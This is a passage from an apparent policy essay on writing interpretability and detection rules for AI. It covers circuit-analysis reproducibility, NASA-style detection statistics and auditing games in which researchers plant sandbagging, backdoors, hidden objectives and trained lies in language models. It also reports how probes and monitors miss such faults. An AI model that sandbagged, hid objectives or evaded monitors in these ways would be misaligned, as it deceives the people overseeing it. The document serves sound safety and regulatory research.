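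*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal to put the burden of proof on the deployer, who must show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever be used in high-stakes settings. A deployer can prove part of this with CORELS, which finds the best possible list of rules for a chosen balance between errors and length, and took less than a minute on the Broward data. But proving that no list of rules is good enough doesn't rule out additive models or points-based scores.

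Rudin also offered a weaker rule that avoids both problems. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would have to try those methods, and a customer or court could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having. A firm might make only a half-hearted attempt at the interpretable methods, though Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage that.

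Rudin's mandate is the best prescriptive rule for decisions about people's lives that are based on tabular data, because an inspector can read the model directly and doesn't have to rely on a fallible technique for looking inside it. Rudin accepts that applying the mandate too broadly could drive firms away from useful work, and lists language generation among the fields that benefit from very complex models. The rule therefore doesn't cover large language models. A prescriptive rule for those would have to name a method for examining an opaque model, and its value would depend on what the method reveals.

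### One technique, thousands of settings

Naming a method makes results comparable only if two competent people who apply it to the same model reach compatible findings. In the August 2026 study of GPT-2 small, Mahale tested whether they do. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

An analyst looking for the circuit behind this behaviour must choose, among other things, how to disable a component, what altered text to use for comparison, which metric to use to judge whether the behaviour has survived, and how small the circuit should be. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only published options, and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. One of the toolkit's seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit passed the threshold.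 The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV, giving the circuit's size and the part of the network where it mostly lay.

The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that a large circuit in the early layers was responsible for the behaviour. This contradicts the second most common statement, from 28.5%, that a small circuit in the late layers was responsible.

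Mahale's flip rate is the probability that two combinations picked at random lead to different statements. If N is the total number of combinations and n is the number that lead to a given statement, then:

flip rate = 1 − [sum of n × (n − 1) over all statements] ÷ [N × (N − 1)]

Suppose ten analysts examine one model. Six attribute a behaviour to the early layers, three to the late layers and one to the middle. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. The two agree in 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 of them, since the analyst who chose the middle agrees with nobody. They disagree in the other 54, so the flip rate is 54/90, or 60%.

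Mahale's "filability" criterion tests whether a finding is stable enough to file, using the share of defensible settings that lead to the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%. The ten analysts' finding fails, because only 60% of them chose the early layers. If eight had chosen the early layers and two the late ones, it would just pass, although two analysts picked at random would still disagree 36% of the time. The criterion is therefore fairly lenient at that tolerance, the loosest Mahale considered, yet the GPT-2 finding falls far short, at 41.1%. Even the vaguest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, differed between 39.5% of pairs.

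A regulator might respond by fixing whichever setting causes the most disagreement. The table shows how much disagreement remained in Mahale's results when the analysts shared one more setting.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Only the toolkit, model and task | 73.2% |
| Also the random seed, which selects the test sentences | 73.1% |
| Also the method of disabling components | 70.1% |
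| Also the evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Also the circuit's size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The metric matters most among the seven settings, but standardising it still leaves 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. A standards body could also fix the wrong setting. The method of disabling components, together with the altered text, accounts for most of the variation in circuit size, but fixing that method reduces disagreement between the statements by only about three percentage points.

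Circuit analysis does find something real. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with circuits drawn at random from the same network. With size held equal, the statements they produced differed in 27% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42% for the random ones. Without that adjustment, the random circuits look more consistent, but only because a large random circuit touches every component and so always produces the same statement.

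Mahale tested whether the differing statements describe a single mechanism in different words by comparing which individual sentences each circuit handled correctly. The overlap was barely better than chance, so the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned repeat on a second model. One of the four metrics supplied 52% of the surviving combinations. The flip rate also gives every published setting equal weight, whereas analysts probably favor a few defaults, so two auditors might agree more often than the flip rate suggests. The result is still a serious problem for a law that requires only "a circuit analysis", because a developer who wants a particular answer could try one defensible setting after another until one produced it.

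### When published studies disagree

Lan and colleagues, who called for shared auditing guidelines in June 2026, begin with a disagreement between two peer-reviewed papers. Both papers examined very small networks that had learned to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Chughtai and co-authors concluded in 2023 that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead found that the networks sort permutations into families called cosets. It also urged researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

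Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had overlooked and used it to unify the two accounts. They also scored explanations by turning each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every possible input. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee or a faster program. The program from their own explanation ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could obtain no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

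This dispute concerned networks with a single hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely. Resolving it still took a third team, and more than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. A regulator with two conflicting filings about a commercial language model would have much less basis for judging between them.

Lan and colleagues argue that early drafts of standards would show where experts disagree, and that the field may grow too large and varied to organise later. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour. Their case supports starting work on guidelines now, without making any of them compulsory yet.

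### Old techniques and empty compliance

Explanation techniques change faster than statutes. The ICO warns that the tools are developing rapidly and that readers will need to look beyond its list. Two of the best-known tools on the list are LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Rudin called both ineffective and untrustworthy in the Senate statement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, by contrast, found that a black box with explanations of this general kind lost little of what an interpretable model would have shown. If Parliament had made the ICO's list compulsory, firms would have to keep using tools whose value is disputed.

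Coglianese and colleagues describe a common remedy, the equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the required technique if it can show that another performs comparably. An engineer can make that comparison for a valve or a fire door, but there is no scale for comparing circuit analysis with another technique. The AI Act's equivalence test for common specifications has the same problem. A regulator that had such a scale would have less need to name a technique.

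A firm can also use a technique properly and learn nothing from it. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. For one photograph of a dog, the map supporting the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". A firm that attached such a map to every decision would fully comply with a rule requiring one.

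Mistakes can also go unnoticed under a rule that names a technique. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes one found while its experiment was being built. Reading LIME's results from the most obvious place in its output reversed the direction of every explanation, so an input that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The experiment now guards against this error by running LIME on a model whose correct explanation is already known. A rule that only requires firms to run LIME would not require this check, and an inspector who checked only that the output was on file would have no reason to suspect a problem. *From Principles to Rules* warns more generally that specific rules can encourage a "box-ticking attitude."

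### Prescribing more, or prescribing less

Supporters of prescriptive rules can reply that the law should specify every setting of the technique. Two analysts would then produce the same statement, and an inspector could confirm it by repeating the run, but the analysts' agreement would show only that they had followed the same instructions.

Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers report that certain components do the reasoning, because restoring those components' normal activity raises the probability of the label "urgent". Auditors repeat the experiment with new prompts and get similar results. When they switch to a different metric, the gap between the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", the effect of several components disappears or reverses. If the law had required the first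 metric, every auditor would have confirmed the researchers' mistake.

Mahale proposes a protocol under which the regulator does not have to choose the settings. The filer lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The filer then reports how many of the combinations agree. This would stop a developer from presenting one convenient result as the only one. However, the filer writes the list and could omit settings that give inconvenient results, so the regulator would still need experts to challenge it. Thousands of runs are feasible on GPT-2 small but could require a very large amount of compute on a frontier model. All the combinations could also give the same wrong answer.

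The law could instead require only the materials that any analysis needs, without prescribing the analysis itself. Lan and colleagues propose that auditors begin by collecting the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics. The ICO advises organisations to record each update to a model and their reasons for choosing a black box. A law could also require access to activations, which the EU's Code of Practice already gives evaluators where appropriate.

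Such a rule keeps much of the appeal of prescription, since inspectors can check compliance against a short list and firms know exactly what to store. It should also go out of date slowly, because later methods will still need the model and its inputs. An outside team could repeat an old analysis with a different metric, or apply a technique that did not exist when the developer released the model.

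The drawback, as with the Code's access clause, is that a developer could comply fully without understanding its model. *From Principles to Rules* recommends that regulators of frontier AI start mainly with broad principles, write specific rules where they already can, and add more as they learn. Access and record-keeping rules still fit this sequence because legislators could write them now, as their usefulness does not depend on which interpretability technique turns out to be best.

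## Rules that require demonstrated detection

A detection rule is a performance rule that requires a developer to show, on models with known faults, that its methods find those faults reliably. Access and record-keeping rules only secure the materials for an investigation, without requiring proof that the developer can investigate successfully.

A rule that requires demonstrated detection has to be precise enough for an inspector to tell whether a developer has passed. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule requiring railroads to stop trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard with one requiring them to keep plants at least three feet from the track. Article 13 of the AI Act resembles the fire-hazard rule, but a detection rule has to be as specific as the three-foot rule.

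NASA has a rule of this kind for metal parts whose failure could destroy a crewed spacecraft. Inspectors must be able to find cracks of a specified size at least 90% of the time, and NASA wants 95% confidence in that figure. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that an inspector using a method outside NASA's established list can demonstrate this on at least 29 specimens with deliberately made flaws.

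### Hubinger's proposal

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) proposed requiring AI developers to show that they understand what kind of model they have trained and why they got it, in addition to testing the model's behaviour. The requirements would be stricter for more capable models. Hubinger worried that a capable model might try to deceive its testers, and that catching it through behavioural tests could be harder than training a safe model in the first place. If passing those tests became synonymous with safety, developers would also have little reason to do more.

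Hubinger wanted a standard independent of any particular method, because the best methods will change and people would accept a neutral standard more easily. The standard also had to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. In a later comment, Hubinger added that it should rest on worst-case guarantees rather than average performance over a narrow set of inputs. Hubinger knew of no test that met these conditions and explained why the existing candidates fell short.

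One candidate was causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by replacing the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if the network's behaviour stays the same. But an explanation that treats the whole network as relevant also passes, because there is nothing to replace. Causal scrubbing also requires explanations to take a particular form, so it isn't neutral between methods. A reply to the post described experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that penalise larger explanations and let an adversary look for parts that the explanation wrongly left out.

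Developers could instead predict how their model will behave in new situations. Hubinger doubted that success on checkable predictions would carry over to dangerous cases, which testers may be unable to stage. A developer could also predict well by training a second, similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either model.

Hubinger objected that auditing games measure how well a tool distinguishes between models, not how well a developer understands one particular model. A detection rule relies on auditing games anyway, so it needs a second step. After proving its method on planted failures, the developer must apply the same method to the model it intends to release and act on the result. Otherwise, the developer could pass the test and then never use the method. NASA's inspections work this way. Under *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture Critical Metallic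 Components*, an interim version of NASA's standard, any crack an inspector finds is grounds for rejecting the part, whatever its size, unless a review board and the responsible authority accept it.

### How an auditing game runs

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game whose rules a regulator could adapt. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one test of ability. The team trained these models to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a password.

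The password provided the ground truth. A faulty model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 samples. This proved that the model was hiding an ability and had not lost it. A sound model could score no more than 5 percentage points below the original model. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, so that the other side could not win just by detecting retraining.

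The blue team didn't know which models were faulty or how the red team had trained them. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them on up to sixteen correct examples. It could compare each model under investigation with a small model it knew to be sound, but not with the others under investigation, because a real auditor may have only one model to examine.

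The blue team then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win outright, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every other model. A referee enforced the rules and scored the evidence for each accusation, which had to earn at least four out of seven for legibility. The blue team lost, but a regulator could use the same rules to test a better method.

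### What the rule must specify

A statute or standard would have to specify in advance most of what Taylor and colleagues decided for their game. The clauses in this table are illustrative.

| Item | Possible clause | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure type | Sandbagging that lowers a test score by at least 10 percentage points | The developer tests for whatever fault is easiest to find |
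| Test models | Copies of the developer's own model, some faulty and some sound | The developer tests its method on a much simpler model |
| Who plants the failures | An outside team approved by the regulator | The developer plants faults that it knows its method can catch |
| Tester's access | The same access and hours as in a real audit before release | The method passes with access that real auditors lack |
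| What counts as a detection | The tester names the faulty model and the affected task before learning the answer | Vague suspicion counts as success |
| False-alarm ceiling | No more than 1% of sound models flagged | A method that flags everything passes |
| Confidence level | 95% confidence that the detection rate exceeds 90% | Three detections out of three are enough |
| Retest | After major retraining, a change of method or twelve months | Developers rely on a result that no longer applies |

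Airport security raised similar questions. In 1983, during its research on explosives detectors, the US Federal Aviation Administration set itself goals for both detection and false alarms. The National Academies' advice on testing such equipment lists choices between live explosives and simulants, between a standard set of bags and passengers' own, and between a dedicated site and an airport. An AI regulator would face much the same trade-off between realism and control. Planting faults in a copy of the newest model makes a test more realistic, but the developer must then let outsiders retrain a valuable and possibly dangerous system.

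The rule must also state whether it approves a method or the people using it. Koshti and colleagues treat the method and the inspector as a unit, so a probability of detection established for one inspector does not automatically cover another. Treating them together seems right for circuit analysis, where Mahale's results show that much depends on the analyst's choices. An automated probe with fixed settings could reasonably get an approval that covers anyone who runs it.

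Approval should lapse when the method or its target changes. Prosser (2023), in a briefing on NASA's inspections, notes that individually tested inspectors must retake the test periodically. The National Academies suggest documenting an explosives detector's exact configuration at certification, so that the manufacturer and the regulator can judge how serious later changes are. For AI, this record would have to include the model version as well as the detection method, because retraining can change the internal activity that a probe reads. Each retest would also need new planted failures, since a team that has seen the answers could pass by remembering them.

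### How many planted failures a test needs

Suppose that a method detects exactly 90% of failures and the rule demands more than 90%. If the method faces n independent planted failures, the probability that it catches all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. The regulator wants this probability to be at most 5%, so that an inadequate method will rarely pass by luck. The smallest suitable n comes from:

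n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(required detection rate)

For a required rate of 90%, the answer is 28.4, which rounds up to 29, the number of specimens in NASA's test. The table gives the results for stricter requirements and the chance that a method detecting 99% of failures would pass.

| Required detection rate, with 95% confidence | Planted failures, with no misses allowed | Chance that a method with a true rate of 99% passes |
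|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 75% |
| Above 95% | 59 | 55% |
| Above 99% | 299 | 5% |

The last column shows that when no misses are allowed, a very good method fails a quarter of the time even under the most lenient requirement. A regulator can reduce this risk by planting more failures and allowing one miss. With 46 planted failures, the test still gives 95% confidence in a detection rate above 90%, but the very good method now passes 92% of the time.

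Retries create the opposite problem. A method that detects only 90% of failures has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-failure test once, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require developers to report all of them.

These calculations also assume that the planted failures are independent. If one team plants 29 backdoors using the same recipe, a method that catches the first will probably catch the rest, so the test provides little more evidence than a single trial. Published AI evaluations often lack this independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results from several developers and found that an OpenAI count referred to repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic count referred to tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count can be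 used directly as the number of independent trials. A detection standard should therefore require failures planted by different teams, with different triggers and training methods, and count only the distinct variations.

Existing auditing games are far too small to meet such a standard. Taylor and colleagues used ten models across a practice game and the final game, and they state that ten is too few for statistical guarantees. Only four of the ten were faulty, so even if the blue team had caught all four, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that its detection rate was above 47%.

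Larger games would take a lot of labor if done by hand. The final game allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 each. At that rate, 29 faulty models and 29 sound ones would take about 2,800 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

Koshti and colleagues wrote a guidebook for cases where an inspector cannot obtain 29 flawed specimens but has an instrument that gives a numerical signal. The strength of each signal carries more information than a hit or miss, so as few as ten flawed specimens can be enough. Probes also produce numerical scores, so the method might work for them too. But it works only if the signals follow a known statistical distribution and grow with the size of the flaw, and a regulator would have to check both assumptions for each kind of AI fault.

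Planting failures takes work, but it ensures that every test contains a failure to find. Waiting for rare failures to appear can take even more work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests of a model's behaviour. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 prompts.

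### False alarms

Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who calls every specimen flawed will detect every flaw. NASA requires inspectors to establish their false-alarm rate but sets no maximum. The guidebook uses 1% in its examples.

Kaur makes a similar point about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. If an attack succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure against a particular model cuts the odds that the model is high-risk by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If the two success rates are equal, a failure doesn't change the odds.

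Even a detection method with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 models, including customised versions of the same system, and one in 1,000 is faulty. The method detects 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It catches 90 of the 100 faulty models, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

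If one model in ten were faulty, about 91% of the same method's alarms would be real. Nobody knows how common most hidden failures are, so a certificate should state the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, because a method that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when one model in 1,000 is faulty.

A regulator could lower the false-alarm ceiling. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the method could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of sound models. Proving this with 95% confidence would require testing the method on more than 3,300 sound models with no false alarms. Even a 1% ceiling would require testing it on 299. At Taylor and colleagues' pace, examining that many sound models would take one person about eight years, so a strict ceiling is realistic only for automated methods.

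An easier solution is to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further. If a second method had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 89% of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, the two methods together would miss 19 of the 100 faulty models instead of 10, and two probes that read the same internal activity might not make independent mistakes.

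False alarms also become more common as a law covers more kinds of failure. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a review of the technical work that AI regulation depends on, warns that monitoring many measures at once can overwhelm engineers with false positives. If a developer ran 20 independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 18% of sound models would set off at least one.

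### Demands for "full" explanation

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) argues that a legislature would be making a contradictory demand if it required developers to explain their models fully instead of using error rates. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. A perfect explanation is equivalent to the model, as Rudin also pointed out, so it must be equally complex. If a model is too complex for a person to understand, a perfect explanation of it would be too.

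Rao concludes that a feasible rule must state which kinds of explanation are acceptable and how much error they may contain, and that people must be able to understand an explanation within those limits. This part of the argument is convincing. A regulator could still fine every developer for failing to provide a full explanation, but in practice officials would have to decide which failures to excuse, applying an unwritten error tolerance. Developers could not know in advance whether they complied.

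Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This claim is less secure, because the proof shows only that a much simpler explanation must disagree with the model on at least one input. That input might almost never occur, so the average error could still be tiny. Rao's results also show that explanations can be far simpler if they cover only a limited range of inputs. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may make contradictory demands, but the article requires transparency to be sufficient, not complete.

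Rao's result does not rule out a detection rule, which requires testing a model for one specified fault and permits stated rates of error. There may be no existing method that can achieve those rates, but a regulator can find out by running the test. This matters because, as *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* states, "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection."

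### Passing without looking inside

A developer might pass the test using only the model's inputs and outputs, for instance by trying thousands of prompts and looking for suspicious changes in the answers. Whether the rule would then still be an interpretability rule depends on what the legislature wanted it to achieve.

If the aim is to keep faulty models off the market, a developer that finds the faults with behavioural methods has done what the law required. Hubinger explicitly did not want a standard that required mechanistic interpretability. Excluding behavioural methods would make the detection rule partly prescriptive and force developers to use a worse method whenever the best one was behavioural. The boundary between behavioural methods and interpretability is also hard to draw. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the blue team could train a suspect model on a correct answer and check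 whether its scores jumped. This changes the model's weights, but nobody has to interpret them.

The opposing view is that interpretability means finding the cause of a behaviour inside the model. A behavioural test can show that a model sandbags without showing why, so the developer may not know how to repair it or whether the same cause will produce other faults. Hubinger's original worry also applies, since a behavioural method might pass on planted failures that are easy to provoke, then fail on a model that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

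That worry is a reason to make the test harder, but it doesn't justify banning a method. The planting team could use a random 40-character password as the trigger for a backdoor. No tester could guess it, so a method that only tries different inputs would miss the backdoor unless it left some other sign in the model's behaviour. The regulator would have little reason to reject a behavioural method that still caught such failures reliably. If only methods that examine the model's internals caught them, developers would have to adopt those methods even though no rule named them.

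A neutral detection rule is therefore the better choice for preventing specified failures, but calling it an interpretability rule would overstate what it requires. A legislature that wants developers to understand the cause of a failure has to require that they be scored on identifying it. Testers could earn credit for identifying the trigger or the training data that produced the fault, because the team that planted the fault knows both. That team usually does not know which circuit in the model carries out the behaviour, so scoring an explanation at that level would require another source of ground truth.

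## What tests with planted failures have shown

Researchers have tested detection methods on planted backdoors, deliberate underperformance, hidden objectives, lies and sabotage. Their success varies so much by type of failure that a single pass mark would make little sense. Backdoors in small, specialised models are the best candidate for a numerical standard. Most tests on large language models use few models or include none without a planted failure, and some results worsen sharply when the planted failure changes slightly.

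### Backdoors

TrojAI is the closest thing to a working detection standard. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models' tasks included recognising road signs, judging the sentiment of a text and spotting malware. The evaluators gave research teams some labelled models for practice and withheld the rest.

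Each team submitted its detector as a finished program. NIST ran it on machines with no internet connection, and the detector estimated the probability that each sealed model contained a backdoor. Teams could submit about every twelve hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test set without seeing it. To check for this, NIST held back a second sealed set in many rounds.

The programme compared two ways of using a model's internals to detect hidden behaviour. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it, was fast and worked best on small models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Every detector could use the model's internals,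 so the programme did not compare these methods with text-only ones.

The best teams did well on the kind of model they had prepared for. In a round on software that detects malicious PDF files, one method reached an AUC of 0.99, meaning it almost always rated backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones. Detectors rarely worked well on other kinds of model. Even among image classifiers, a detector that did well in one round often did poorly on the next round's models, although one team's later entries did better. A certificate based on such a test should therefore state the type of model it covers.

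The results for language models are less conclusive than they look. In one round, the leading detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, catching all six would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate was above about 61%.

The backdoors in that round were also unusually reliable, because evaluators had admitted only those that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors don't always reduce detection that much. In an earlier round on question answering, they had lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. A standard has to include weak backdoors because they are still dangerous if an attacker can try many times.

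Probes also detected backdoors in language models, with an average AUC of 0.998 or 0.865 depending on how the evaluators had trained the backdoor in. The evaluators built these probes from inputs that contained the real trigger, which an inspector would not normally have. The backdoors therefore left a readable trace inside the models, but an inspector without the trigger might not be able to find it.

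False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some models with no planted trojan had "natural trojans", weaknesses such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A detector that flags such a model has found a real defect, but the scoring counts the flag as a mistake. A legal standard would have to specify how to score these cases. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to tune their detectors to ignore defects that an attacker could exploit.

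Sample size is a smaller problem for simple models. One round on sentiment analysis had 480 models in its test set and another 480 in reserve. If half of the test set had backdoors and a detector caught all of them, its true detection rate would be above 98% with 95% confidence, provided the backdoors were varied enough to count as independent.

### Deliberate underperformance

An audit of larger models can go badly, as it did in the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The final game had two sandbagging models and three sound ones. The researchers studied ten detection methods, three of them only after the blue team had learned which models were sandbagging.

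In the first phase, without training the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It caught one sandbagging model and missed the other, which it described as the only model fit for deployment. It also put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three sound models. One of these was a padded copy of the small model that the team had received as a known-sound reference, and it behaved exactly like the original. The team had expected a more capable model and found the copy's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

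In the second phase, the team could train the models on correct answers. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed and cleared one of the sound models, but it lost confidence in its one correct accusation. It finished with two of the five models judged correctly, having caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged two of the three sound ones.

Methods that examine a model's internals did better than methods that examine its text. Deception probes gave consistently high scores to the model that underperformed across many tasks, while the team found nothing suspicious in its answers. However, harmless quirks also triggered the probes, and they failed on the second sandbagging model, which underperformed on only one task. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning. A detection standard should therefore score the verdict that a team reaches with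 a tool.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tasks they had sandbagged, although the researchers confirmed one of these results only after the game. Detection was harder because models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

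### Hidden objectives and habits

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model tended to do whatever it had learned that automated scorers reward, even when this served users badly. It had learned of 52 scorers' preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. To win, a team had to identify this objective and list more than 90% of the preferences.

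The table shows each team's access and result. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can inspect and label.

| Team | Access | Methods behind the result | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and text prompts | Succeeded | 31 |
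| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Text prompts and keyword search of the data | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Text prompts | Failed, finding under 15% of the preferences | More than 70 |

Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than interpretability. Team 3 had the weights but used only text prompts and the data. Marks and colleagues later found that the fastest team could have used an ordinary semantic search of the data instead of the internal tool, although the tool did better than search on some queries. The game may have been unusually easy for teams with the data, because about one document in 10,000 described the preferences outright. It also used one faulty model and no sound ones, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

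The scoring is still useful for rule-writers. Marks and colleagues required each team to identify the cause of the behaviour and predict related behaviours, which tests understanding more directly than asking only whether the model is faulty.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, each to show one of 14 behaviours without admitting to it. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for one country's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

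When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs, even with ten guesses. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied text prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

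These averages conceal large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified a bias towards animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. A developer could meet a pass mark for average success while regularly missing one of the behaviours, so a standard would need a separate mark for each. It should also penalise wrong guesses. Every model in the benchmark was faulty and the nine spare guesses carried no penalty, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

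### Lies and sabotage

Early results for lie-detecting probes were overstated. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a 2025 study that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. A regulator that had copied the published figure into a standard would have required a detection rate that the method could not reach.

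Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on 31 models that they had instructed to lie and 13 that they had trained to lie. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it identified correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. Two of the detectors were probes, and a third used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. These three had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on instructed lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained lies. The fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. The comparison favoured this detector because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

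They also questioned the ground truth of older tests. By their definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it states. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. In either case, a detector that reported no lie would be right. In seven families of existing test models, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. An approved planting team would therefore have to prove that a model trained to lie believes the opposite of what it says, just as Taylor and colleagues used a password to prove that a model was hiding an ability.

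Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results with larger probes and about 153,000 training examples. They tested whether the probes could separate false denials of a goal from true ones in eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for the last. A simpler method that does not read internals did about as well. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and denying a lie, and its median AUC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

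One of the eight models promoted a particular company to business customers but behaved normally with users of a free service. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not, in effect, believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe was technically correct not to flag those denials, but an auditor who questioned the model as a free user would still approve a model that misled business customers.

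Probes are more convincing as monitors of AI agents. In two sets of simulated office and computing tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed some agents to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes had AUCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For one large model, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor, at a fraction of the cost. Some leading commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests, so the comparison may understate what text monitors can do.

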